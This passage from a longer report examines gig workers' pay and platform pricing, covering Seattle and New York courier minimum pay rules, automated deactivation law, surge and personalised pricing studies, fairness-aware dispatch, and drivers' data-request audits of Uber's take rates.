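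A more favourable 2026 study by Seattle's Office of Labor Standards found that pay had risen to $16 an hour, counting time spent looking for jobs, and that the numbers of workers and orders had also increased, as KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law* reports. The study covered about 92,000 workers and the law's first 18 months, according to *Seattle Report Says Gig Pay Law Lifts Delivery Worker Earnings*. DoorDash, however, says its Seattle couriers earned over 20% less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023.

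Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counts. An and colleagues also found that regular couriers' monthly base pay rose but lower tips cancelled the gain, so pay would look better in a measure that left out tips. The city's data cover far more people and a longer period. The economists' comparison with the rest of the state better separates the law's effect from other market changes, but it ends after less than seven months and covers only couriers who used Gridwise.

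### New York's hourly floor for couriers

New York chose an hourly minimum for restaurant couriers, which began at $17.96 in December 2023 and is now $22.13. Lebowitz (2026) explains in *'Really Precarious'* that it covers delivery time and part of the time a courier is signed in but not delivering. Waiting therefore costs the platform money in New York, but not in Seattle.

Uber Eats and DoorDash removed the option to tip at checkout in the same week that enforcement of New York City's minimum pay rule began, so customers there could tip only after ordering. The average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 per delivery to $0.93 within a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. Tips held steady on apps that left their checkout unchanged, so the redesign probably caused most of the drop.

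The city responded with another rule, which since 26 January 2026 has required the apps to offer a tip option before or during checkout, including one of at least 10%. Uber Eats and DoorDash sued to stop it. The department's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) found that average tips rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before the rule took effect to $2.29 in the four weeks after. Tips remain below the old average of $3.66, partly because the apps have at times suggested smaller tips in New York than elsewhere.

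The platforms also limited who could work. Couriers used to log in whenever they liked, but Lebowitz reports that the apps now schedule shifts and sometimes lock people out of the schedule. According to early figures from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, couriers' combined weekly pay before tips was $24.9 million in the first quarter of 2024, 149% more than a year earlier, while pay per hour had risen from $5.89 to $16.95. Dividing weekly pay by hourly pay gives about 1.47 million hours a week, about 14% fewer than the 1.70 million a year earlier. Couriers' total earnings, including tips, still rose 42%.

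The higher pay has lasted. Hourly earnings including tips rose from $10.48 before the floor to $27.32 in July 2026, and weekly orders grew from 2.6 million to 3.3 million. The city has no comparison group, so its figures cannot show how many orders there would have been without the floor. The hourly average also excludes people who wanted a shift and could not get one.

An hourly floor may also increase the pressure on couriers to hurry. At $22.13 an hour, a courier who makes three deliveries in an hour costs the platform $7.38 per delivery, while one who makes two costs $11.07. Lebowitz describes a courier whom DoorDash removed after telling him he "wasn't driving his car fast enough". A single complaint does not show that the floor caused his removal, but the floor would encourage such removals.

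Some companies have been accused of avoiding the minimum altogether. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes large apps and intermediaries getting around it. The NYC Mayor's Office (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash*, announced the city's largest recovery so far. The department will set new minimum rates in 2027 for all contracted delivery workers.

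### Higher pay or open access

The model An and colleagues use to interpret Seattle also helps explain New York. In the model, a pay floor on each task raises earnings only if new workers cannot enter freely and customers do not cut back much when prices rise. Seattle left entry open and waiting time unpaid, so more couriers shared fewer deliveries until the gain disappeared. New York made platforms pay for some waiting time. The platforms then restricted access, which kept the remaining couriers busier and protected their higher pay.

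The best evidence for minimum pay rules comes from New York, where couriers who got work earned far more per hour and platforms had a reason to reduce unpaid waiting. But restricting logins to reduce that waiting also excludes people, including some who chose the work because they could log in at any time. Someone who needs five hours of work on a particular evening may prefer a low rate to no shift.

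Pay floors can also reduce the amount of work by raising prices. An and colleagues cite a study of New York's 2019 ride-hailing floor by Koustas, Parrott and Reich, which found that a 10% higher price on a route reduced trips by about 7%. They also cite an experiment by Horton that set minimum hourly wages on a random subset of job postings in an online labour market. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and cuts in hours largely offset the higher wages. A floor need not shrink a market, since New York's delivery orders grew under one, but they might have grown faster without it.

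### Rules on how platforms decide

Lockouts and removals are harder to regulate with a minimum pay rate, because a worker who cannot log in earns nothing, whatever the rate. New York City has passed a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires delivery apps to give couriers notice, a reason and a way to appeal before permanently removing them. The law largely does not cover temporary lockouts. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing the city over the law, according to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026).

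The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use, the main factors behind those systems' decisions, and the relative importance of each factor. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons and a review. These protections also cover self-employed workers. Under the directive, people who work under a platform's direction and control are presumed to be employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive does not set a rate of pay. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and workers' practical rights depend on how each country does so.

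Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking that rule between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

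Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that by October 2026 Uber had appealed and no court had given a final ruling, and that the violations have stopped. Drivers have since brought a separate claim in Amsterdam over automated pay-setting.

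The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, and the penalty came six years later. Human review could protect drivers sooner if reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software. A reviewer who sees only a rating and the threshold for removal will usually reach the same decision as the software.

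## Who gains and who loses: economic models and group comparisons

Before-and-after comparisons work only for rules that somebody has introduced. To estimate what would happen under an untried rule, such as Uber without surge pricing, economists build a structural model. They write down the choices riders and drivers face, estimate from real data how strongly people respond to prices and waits, and then simulate the market under the new rule. The simulation estimates gains and losses for everyone, but these estimates depend on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

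### Surge pricing against uniform pricing

Castillo built such a model from about half a million Uber trips in central Houston in March and April 2017, when Lyft had left the city and Uber had no rival app there. Riders in the model decide whether to open the app and whether to request a trip. Drivers decide when to start and stop work and where to go while idle. The model calculates pickup times from the positions of the free cars.

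Measuring how riders respond to price is hard because surges happen when many people want cars, so a simple comparison could suggest that high prices attract riders. Castillo used Uber's rounding of its price multipliers to address this. If the software calculates 1.24 at one moment and 1.26 at another, and rounds to the nearest tenth, riders see 1.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The price differs by 8% while market conditions are almost identical, so any difference in requests is probably due to the price. Castillo used Uber's experiments to estimate slower responses, such as how often people open the app when they expect higher fares.

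The simulation replaces surge pricing with uniform pricing, so fares depend only on distance and duration. Riders and drivers adjust their choices until those choices are consistent with the waits and earnings that result.

In the published version, Castillo finds that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue, which is the total amount riders pay. Riders gain the equivalent of 3.57% of gross revenue, while drivers lose 0.98% and Uber loses 0.50% in current profits. On a $12 trip, roughly the average in the data, the rider gains 43 cents, the driver loses 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents.

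Surge pricing saves time for both riders and drivers, but riders value their time more. It also gives scarce cars to the riders who will pay most for them, which doesn't benefit drivers. And because surge pricing prevents "wild goose chases", in which drivers travel long distances to pick up riders, Uber can charge less on average than it would have to under a single price.

In a draft from October 2020, Castillo found that Uber's overall prices in Houston were well below the level that would have maximised short-run profit, and matched the level that was best for riders. A company might accept lower short-run profits to keep its customers. The finding describes Uber in 2017, before it separated fares from drivers' pay in most places, and the company's objective may have changed since.

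In the published results, riders at every income level gain from surge pricing. Among drivers, those who work long hours lose most, especially women. Surge pricing raises earnings at busy times and lowers them at quiet times, which people who drive all day probably cannot avoid.

Castillo's estimates changed a good deal between versions. Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019) reproduced the earliest of these four sets.

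| Version | Total welfare | Riders | Drivers | Uber's current profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | +3.66% | +6.52% | −1.63% | −1.18% |
| January 2020 | +3.53% | +6.97% | −1.97% | −1.42% |
| October 2020 | +1.59% | +5.25% | −1.81% | −1.77% |
| Published, 2025 | +2.15% | +3.57% | −0.98% | −0.50% |

Riders gain and drivers lose from surge pricing in every version of Castillo's paper, but both effects were about twice as large in January 2020 as in the published version. The two 2020 drafts use the same weeks of Houston data, so the differences between them come from the model. One assumption that changed was the uniform price Uber would charge without surge pricing, which is not in any record because Uber never set it. In January, Castillo assumed that Uber would balance its profits against riders' and drivers' interests, with weights inferred from its actual fares and commission.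 By October, Castillo assumed that Uber would choose the price best for riders. In general, a higher assumed uniform price makes surge pricing look better for riders and worse for drivers. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

Even the largest estimate is small compared with the value of having the service at all. Hall's 2026 review cites a study by Cohen and colleagues in which riders gained $1.60 of value beyond the fare for every dollar they spent on UberX. The published figure for surge pricing is less than four cents per dollar.

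### Surge pricing comes to Guangzhou

A Chinese platform introduced surge pricing in Guangzhou on 11 October 2019 and in nearby Shenzhen two months later. Wei Miao, Christopher Tang and colleagues used the delay to compare drivers in the two cities, with records of 4.4 million rides by 17,400 drivers. The platform paid drivers 80% of the fare and no bonuses, so the researchers could calculate earnings exactly. Tang reports the results in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, published in the South China Morning Post. The last row of the table below is calculated from the two rows above it.

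| | Part-time drivers | Full-time drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 74% | 26% |
| Days worked per week | 1.4 | more than 5 |
| Change in hours | +17% | −2% |
| Change in weekly earnings | +21.3% | −7.8% |
| Change in earnings per hour | about +4% | about −6% |

Most of the part-timers' gain came from working more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* explains that drivers crowded into surge hours, when about 20% more of them were on the road than in Shenzhen. The average driver completed fewer trips and earned less per day. Part-timers could make up for this by working extra days, but full-timers were already working nearly every day they could.

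The study's headline figure, a 13.7% rise in weekly earnings per driver, hides much of this. It equals the average of the two groups' changes weighted by the number of drivers in each, so someone who drives one day a week counts as much as someone who drives six. Weighting by days worked instead gives a rise of only 4% or 5%.

Drivers as a group lose in Castillo's model but gain slightly in Guangzhou. Castillo's model compares surge pricing with a higher uniform price, while the Guangzhou study compares it with the platform's ordinary fares before surge pricing. Both studies suggest that surge pricing is worst for people who drive for a living. The Guangzhou evidence doesn't depend on a model of Uber's pricing, but it covers only two months and one pair of cities. Anything else that changed in Guangzhou that autumn would also affect the results.

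### A different price for each rider

Surge pricing charges everyone in the same place at the same time the same rate. A platform that knows a rider's history could instead set the price by what that rider is likely to pay. Suppose a trip costs $5 to provide, and one rider would pay up to $12 and another up to $7. If the platform has to charge both the same, it charges $12 and the second rider doesn't take the trip. With personalised prices, it can charge the second rider $7 and sell two trips. But if the first rider would pay only $8, the best single price is $7, and personalised pricing costs that rider an extra dollar. Whether riders gain overall depends on how much they differ in what they would pay.

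In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) measured how much riders differ in the value they place on time. They used data from Liftago, an app for licensed taxis in Prague that takes a 10% commission. Several nearby drivers bid for each trip, and the rider chooses among offers with different prices and waits. Each choice shows how the rider trades money against time, and the data cover 1.9 million requests, many from the same people. On average, riders would pay about $14 to avoid an hour of waiting, and the top quarter would pay about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter.

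The researchers then simulated what would happen if Liftago replaced the auction with its own prices and set drivers' pay separately. In the simulation, the platform had to pay drivers enough that they would take part. The dollar totals below are for evening trips on the most common route.

| | Current auction | Platform prices, no personal data | Personalised prices | Prices based on the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
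| Requests that become trips | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 | $6.51 |
| Riders' gain | $1.109m | $0.739m | $0.722m | $0.751m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.093m | $0.259m | $0.293m | $0.249m |
| Platform's profit | $0.417m | $1.171m | $1.262m | $1.179m |

Nearly all the harm to riders and drivers comes from the first step, when the platform takes control of both prices. Riders lose a third of their gain and drivers lose three-quarters of their profit before the platform uses any personal data. Adding personal data then reduces riders' gain by a further 2% on average, although 62.5% of riders are better off. The gain nearly triples for riders most sensitive to price and waiting and halves for the least sensitive. Drivers' profit rises by 13%, mainly because more trips take place.

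Personalised pricing looks mildly beneficial compared with a platform that already sets both prices, and very harmful compared with an auction. Uber and Lyft already set both prices under upfront pricing, so the first comparison is more relevant to them. But the size of the losses may not carry over to them. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, notes that the simulation assumes drivers stay, because Liftago supplies only a small part of their income. Drivers on a larger platform might leave if it cut their pay this much, which would limit what the platform could gain.

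The last column shows a pricing scheme that needs no personal history. The platform charges more for a quick pickup and less for a slow one, and lets riders choose. Riders do slightly better than under either of the other two schemes, but drivers do slightly worse. Lyft's "wait and save" discount works on the same principle.

### Different quotes for the same ride

For *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports recruited 174 volunteers in March and April 2026 to check prices on Uber and Lyft at nearly the same moment. On 30 routes that the volunteers priced without travelling, the highest group of prices was typically about 50% above the lowest. For one Lyft trip across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices, ranging from less than $31 to about $65.

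Discounts seem to account for much of the spread in prices. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded the price of the same Lyft trip within a single minute. The starting fares clustered around $12.93 and $14.99, a 16% difference. After discounts, prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Nearly 11% of the advertised discounts appeared to be fake. One rider saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced with $65.95, while 40 others on the same route saw prices within a few cents of $65.95.

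Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares, though they do use it for discounts and promotions. Uber argues its prices change almost every second, so two requests a few seconds apart are not for the same trip. It also says a crossed-out price labelled "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares, not a discount. Lyft suggests that dozens of people checking one route at once may have raised the price. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing, doubts that so few people could have had such a large effect.

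Consumer Reports did not control for driver supply, estimated arrival times or the exact position of each phone, and it does not claim that the base fares were personalised. Its results show that quotes vary widely but not who gets the low ones, and the Prague study suggests that who gets them matters a great deal. Discounts for people who could not otherwise afford the trip have a very different effect from discounts for people who happen to compare apps. A stronger test would create accounts with different ride histories, place the phones side by side and randomise the order of the requests.

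### Fares by neighbourhood in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish anonymised trip records, which researchers can use to compare neighbourhoods. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and removed shared rides and incomplete records, leaving about 68 million. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared tracts with different demographics.

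Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents (Cohen's d of 0.32), more poverty (0.28), more young people (0.69) and more highly educated people (0.24). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so these figures don't convert directly into dollars. The first two differences are modest by the usual standards for this measure.

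The paper calls these differences "AI bias", which it defines as any difference in fares associated with a neighbourhood's demographics, whether or not anyone intended it. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics, according to Consumer Reports. The city's records contain nothing about individual riders, so a white visitor may have paid a high fare in a mostly non-white area. The records also round fares to the nearest $2.50, so a $6.20 fare appears as $5 and a $6.30 fare as $7.50.

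Fare per mile can be a misleading way to compare neighbourhoods. If a trip costs $2 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.70 a mile. A neighbourhood where people take short trips will therefore look expensive even if everyone pays by the same formula. Slow traffic has a similar effect when the formula also charges by the minute. Young, educated neighbourhoods had higher fares too, which suggests that part of the pattern reflects busy districts near the centre. GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, from Caliskan's university, reports that speed and demand affected prices most.

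Pandey and Caliskan respond to this kind of explanation that residents cannot control demand, supply or trip duration, yet pay for all three. That is a fair point about who bears the cost, but it does not show what a city should change. If fares are high in a poor district because few drivers go there, a fare cap could leave residents with longer waits or no car. In Castillo's October 2020 draft, low-income riders gained most from surge pricing. Both findings could be true, since Castillo compares two pricing rules for the same riders, while the Chicago study compares different neighbourhoods under one rule.

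### Men's and women's earnings

Drivers' earnings also differ between groups. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that men earned about 7% more per hour than women. One of the researchers, Jonathan Hall, worked at Uber.

According to Cook and colleagues, three factors explain the whole earnings gap between men and women. Men drove 2.2% faster on average, which accounts for half of it. They also had more experience on the platform, and drivers earn more as they learn, which accounts for a third. The rest is because men drove more in places with higher surge and shorter waits.

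If these three factors are enough to explain the gap, it arises because the pay system rewards speed, experience and a willingness to drive in certain places, and it can arise even if the software treats men and women the same. A company can still change those rewards. Paying more by the minute and less by the mile would reduce the advantage of driving fast, which might also make the roads safer. An incentive-compatible pay rule would make experience matter less. The choice of where to drive is harder to judge. A woman who avoids a lucrative area at night because she feels unsafe there gives up income to avoid a risk that the earnings data do not record.

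Upfront pricing could also let a platform offer some drivers less than others for the same trip. *Gender Differences in Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2021) reports field experiments on how gig drivers respond to pay. Women's hours were twice as responsive as men's to changes in pay across the market, but there was no evidence that women were less likely to switch to another company when its relative pay improved. Caldwell and Oehlsen conclude that, in settings like this one, companies have little incentive to pay women less than equally productive men. Their conclusion concerns averages for men and women, so a platform with data on individual drivers could still identify people of either sex who rarely refuse a low offer.

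### Dispatch rules that share out income

A platform can also use dispatch to reduce differences in drivers' earnings. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019) uses a simulation to show that even identical drivers can end up with unequal incomes. Drivers' actual incomes are unequal too, and inequality among Uber drivers in the UK grew after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023.

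Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, examined a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The app always sent the nearest free car. The lower-earning half of drivers received 28% of the income and the top fifth received 40%, while the bottom tenth earned almost nothing. Some of this reflects different working hours, so the researchers propose that income should be equal per hour of availability:

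driver i's income / driver i's active time = driver j's income / driver j's active time, for every pair of drivers.

In the earlier example with two drivers, A earned £40 and B earned £90. If A was available for four hours and B for nine, both made £10 an hour, and the platform would have no reason to favour A. The rule does not have to hold for every match, because a driver who has a bad Monday can catch up by Friday. This gives the platform more freedom to keep pickups short.

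The simplest way to equalise incomes is to give each job to the driver who has earned least. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that this made incomes almost equal but gave customers the worst service of the methods tested. An objective that counted both drivers' incomes and customers' waits did better on both, partly because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests. Sühr and colleagues are more cautious about customers' waits, writing that they rose only "within reasonable bounds". The city studied had far more taxis than it needed, with 200 to 650 available at a time and never more than 75 jobs. Sending the second-nearest car adds little to the wait when several free cars are nearby, but the same rule could send drivers much further in a city with few free cars.

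*Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) adds fairness to an ordinary match score. In simplified form:

new score = old score + δ × (average income − driver's income) × value of the trip,

where incomes run from 0 to 1 and δ sets how much equality counts. Suppose the average income is 0.6 and a trip is worth 20. Driver A has an income of 0.4 and an old score of 10, and driver B has an income of 0.9 and an old score of 15. With δ at 1, A's score rises to 14 and B's falls to 9, so A gets the trip. A second version gives a bonus to drivers below the average but takes nothing from those above it. B then keeps a score of 15 and gets the trip, unless the platform raises δ.

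Other designs handle the trade-off differently. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020) has one setting for equality and another for total revenue. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) gives a large language model each driver's earnings, completed orders and idle time, and prompts it to weigh them against order value and pickup distance. *HCRide* (2025) minimises total waiting time and evens out waits between passengers, while treating drivers' preferences as a constraint. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) redistributes income instead of trips, by collecting a percentage of every driver's income and sharing it out. Passengers don't have to wait longer under that scheme, but drivers keep less of what they earn from each extra trip, so some may work less.

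None of the formulas above accounts for drivers who change their behaviour to benefit from the rule. Suppose two drivers are online for ten hours. One accepts every trip and makes $150, while the other refuses all the short ones and makes $100. A rule that equalises hourly income would send the next well-paid trip to the driver who refused. A driver who spent half the day working for a rival app would also look underpaid and get priority. The platform could remove the reward for refusing by counting refused fares as income, but this would also penalise drivers who turn down a trip because it seems unsafe.

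## Audits built from drivers' own trip records

Uber's own records could settle many arguments about drivers' pay, and drivers in the UK and the European Union have a legal right to part of them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets anyone request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for a driver includes trips, payments and time online. One driver's file reveals little about a pricing system, but pooled files can show patterns that drivers can't see in the app.

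Binns and colleagues at Oxford carried out the first large audit of this kind. They spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files data requests on drivers' behalf. 258 UK drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically answered each request with 40 to 45 files that had no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. Fifteen drivers attended a workshop that helped decide what to measure. The drivers wanted to know what they earned per hour online, how much Uber kept, how long they waited, and whether refusing trips reduced the offers they got later.

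The 258 drivers were volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. About 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of all drivers in London's private hire trade, though an earlier study using Uber's own data put the share among Uber drivers at 52%. The files cover only Uber, so a driver may have been carrying a rider for a rival during an hour that looks like standby time.

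### Lower hourly pay, mostly from longer waits

Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a trip. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends online and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated pay both ways for the year before and the year after February 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. The pay figures below account for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other vehicle costs. The last row is the ratio of the two rows above it.

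| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour online | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour driving to a pickup or carrying a rider | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Implied share of online time spent on those two activities | 60% | 53% | |

Extra standby time accounted for £2.48 of the £3.14 fall in pay per hour online. If drivers had stayed busy for 60% of their time, the lower rate for busy hours would have cost them about 66p per hour online. In most months after the start of 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for a job than carrying riders.

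Longer waits could have several causes. A new pricing formula could lengthen them if higher fares put riders off. An influx of drivers could do the same. New drivers had wiped out the gains from Uber's earlier fare rises, and drivers at the workshop complained of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Traffic and demand were changing too. Uber left no comparable group of drivers on the old system, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting.

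### How a steady average can hide a larger cut

The evidence on take rates is more direct, because Uber used to keep the same percentage of every fare. By 2021 that was 25%. Under dynamic pricing the average across trips was still 25%, which supports Uber's statement that its share was stable, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid.

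Those loss-making and low-margin trips pull the average below the median. If Uber keeps 35%, 32%, 29%, 27% and 2% of five fares, the average is 25%, although it keeps more than that on four of the five.

Averaging take rates across trips also gives a cheap trip as much weight as an expensive one. Suppose Uber keeps 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare. The average take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £18.50 (50p plus £18) of the £50 total, or 37%. Binns and colleagues found higher take rates on higher fares. Dividing total fees by total fares avoids the problem, and Uber told drivers to use that method when it explained why its fee now varied from trip to trip.

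Uber's weekly figures also differ from the audit's because Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share. On a £20 trip with a £4 discount and £14 for the driver, the audit would record a take rate of 30%. Uber receives £16 and keeps £2 of it, or 12.5%. The researchers argue that the full price shows how Uber values the trip, and that Uber chooses to offer discounts. Using the full price is reasonable for studying pricing, but it overstates what Uber keeps.

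They also estimated Uber's surplus, meaning riders' fares minus drivers' pay, per hour that drivers spent on trips. It rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The year before dynamic pricing is missing because in February 2022 Uber changed what its fare field recorded, and it restored the old meaning only a year later.

Binns and colleagues attribute the rise in surplus to the larger cuts from expensive trips, but inflation and a change in commission could also have contributed. They do not describe these two figures as adjusted for inflation. Their data also show a 20% commission before 2021 and 25% afterwards, so the earlier period mixes the two rates. If fares rose by 25% in line with general prices, and the average commission in the earlier period was about 22.5%, the surplus would have risen by 39% even if Uber had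 kept taking a flat 25%. The 38% rise is therefore weak evidence about dynamic pricing, although dynamic pricing plainly makes take rates vary from trip to trip.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* quotes Binns making a stronger claim, that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The published chart groups trips by take rate, and that grouping alone can create the pattern. For example, four trips of equal length could cover each combination of a £20 or £30 fare and £12 or £18 in pay. The take rate would be highest (60%) on the trip with the high fare and low pay, and lowest (10%) on the trip with the low fare and high pay, yet drivers would earn £15 on average at either fare. The chart does show that drivers no longer gain in proportion when riders pay more. The researchers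 would need to group trips by fare to find out whether drivers actually earn less.

### The drivers who stayed throughout

Averages can also change because different people are driving. Binns and colleagues therefore followed 114 drivers who had records for both the year before and the year after the change. Their average pay per hour online fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers earning less per hour and 21 earning more.

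The paper calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but the published figures show a smaller one. The 114 drivers lost £1.45 an hour, or 8%, while the overall average fell by £3.14, or 14%. Perhaps only the overall figures are adjusted for inflation. If the smaller group's figures are unadjusted and prices rose by 9% between the two years, those drivers lost about 15% in real terms, slightly more than the average. Some of the 21 who appeared to gain may then also have earned less in real terms.

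The two groups of drivers had earned similar amounts before February 2023. Afterwards their pay diverged, then partly converged towards the end of 2024. Binns and colleagues take this as a sign of growing inequality, but they sorted the drivers by whether their pay had risen or fallen, so some divergence was inevitable. Drivers' earnings go up and down every year, so the same sorting applied to 2018 and 2019 would also have produced diverging lines. A better check would be whether the spread of hourly pay across all 114 drivers widened more than in earlier years.

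The two groups did not differ in hours worked or years of experience, but drivers whose pay held up accepted a somewhat higher share of offers. At the workshop, one driver described accepting unwanted trips for fear that the system was "trying to ignore me" after two refusals. The data are consistent with a penalty for refusing, but equally consistent with drivers refusing less often because they get better offers.

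### Whether old trips still predicted pay

Experienced drivers know roughly what a trip will pay and where to find good trips. To test whether dynamic pricing had made this knowledge useless, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. The models had more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

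A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, with an R² of 0.84, but the results for the next two years were much stranger.

| Year of the training trips | R² for pay in 2023 | R² for pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

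Models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 quite well, and one trained on 2019 data explained 83% of the variation in pay in 2024. The model trained on 2022 data failed badly, which fits Binns and colleagues' conclusion that data from before dynamic pricing predict pay in 2023 and 2024 poorly. But if dynamic pricing had broken the link between a trip's features and its pay, the older models should have failed too.

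An R² of −54 means the errors were far larger than a driver's outdated hunches would produce. A change in a variable's meaning or scale could cause this. Uber did change at least one field in February 2022, though it is unclear whether the models used it. The pattern is odd even before dynamic pricing, since 2019 trips failed to predict 2020 pay while 2017 trips predicted it well.

Models trained and tested on trips from the same year did about as well after the change (0.86 in 2023 and 0.89 in 2024) as before it (0.86 in 2022). Pay still depended mostly on trip features, in a way a computer could learn. A driver without a pool of 1.5 million trips would learn more slowly, and the researchers reasonably expect the transition to have been disruptive. Drivers now see the pay for each trip before accepting it, so their harder problem is guessing which offers will come next. The researchers did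 not test that with these models.

### Three American drivers over a decade

American evidence on take rates goes back further but comes from far fewer people. In 2025, Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, published an analysis of 24,532 trips by a single Uber driver. Uber's take rate on those trips rose from 32% before upfront pricing to 42% after it. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) uses this result in its case against the company.

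In June 2026 Sherman followed this with the trip histories of three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips between them. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026), each had driven in the same city for at least five years, mainly on UberX and mid-priced services. This made the trips easier to compare over time. In Uber's early years the three kept 80 to 85 cents of every dollar riders paid. According to Sellers's *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (2026), that fell to about 60 cents when Uber cut drivers' pay in 2019. By 2026 Uber's take rate had passed 50% in some cities.

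A large part of that increase came before upfront pricing. The 2019 cut caused a loss of 20 to 25 cents on the dollar, which is larger than the later fall from about 60 cents to less than 50. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* also dates the start of the widening gap to 2019 and reports a sharp increase in 2022.

After 2022 the drivers' pay stayed roughly flat while riders' fares kept rising. This is compatible with Uber's statement to The Markup in 2022 that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used upfront fares for more than six months. If a driver earns $13.60 from a $20 trip, the take rate is 32%. If the fare rises to $23.45 and the pay stays the same, the take rate rises to 42%. The driver gets none of the increase, and inflation reduces what the $13.60 will buy.

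Three drivers' long careers can show how the terms changed for them, but cannot establish an average for a city or the country. Uber made the same objection, saying that Sherman "relies on a few individual stories". It put its take rate at about 21% in the third quarter of 2025, after insurance and third-party costs, and median earnings at more than $30 per "utilized hour", including tips. Utilized hours exclude standby time, which made a large difference in the British data.

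In Seattle, a drivers' union used a much larger set of records, members' tax data covering more than 1.4 million trips. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) estimates that Uber kept an average of $4.69 per trip in 2019 and $13.06, or 35% of the fare, in 2024. The union had an interest in a high figure because it was campaigning against Uber's claim that minimum pay rules had made the city's rides expensive. Its 35% estimate is still well below Sherman's 50% and well above Uber's 21%.

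### What counts as Uber's share

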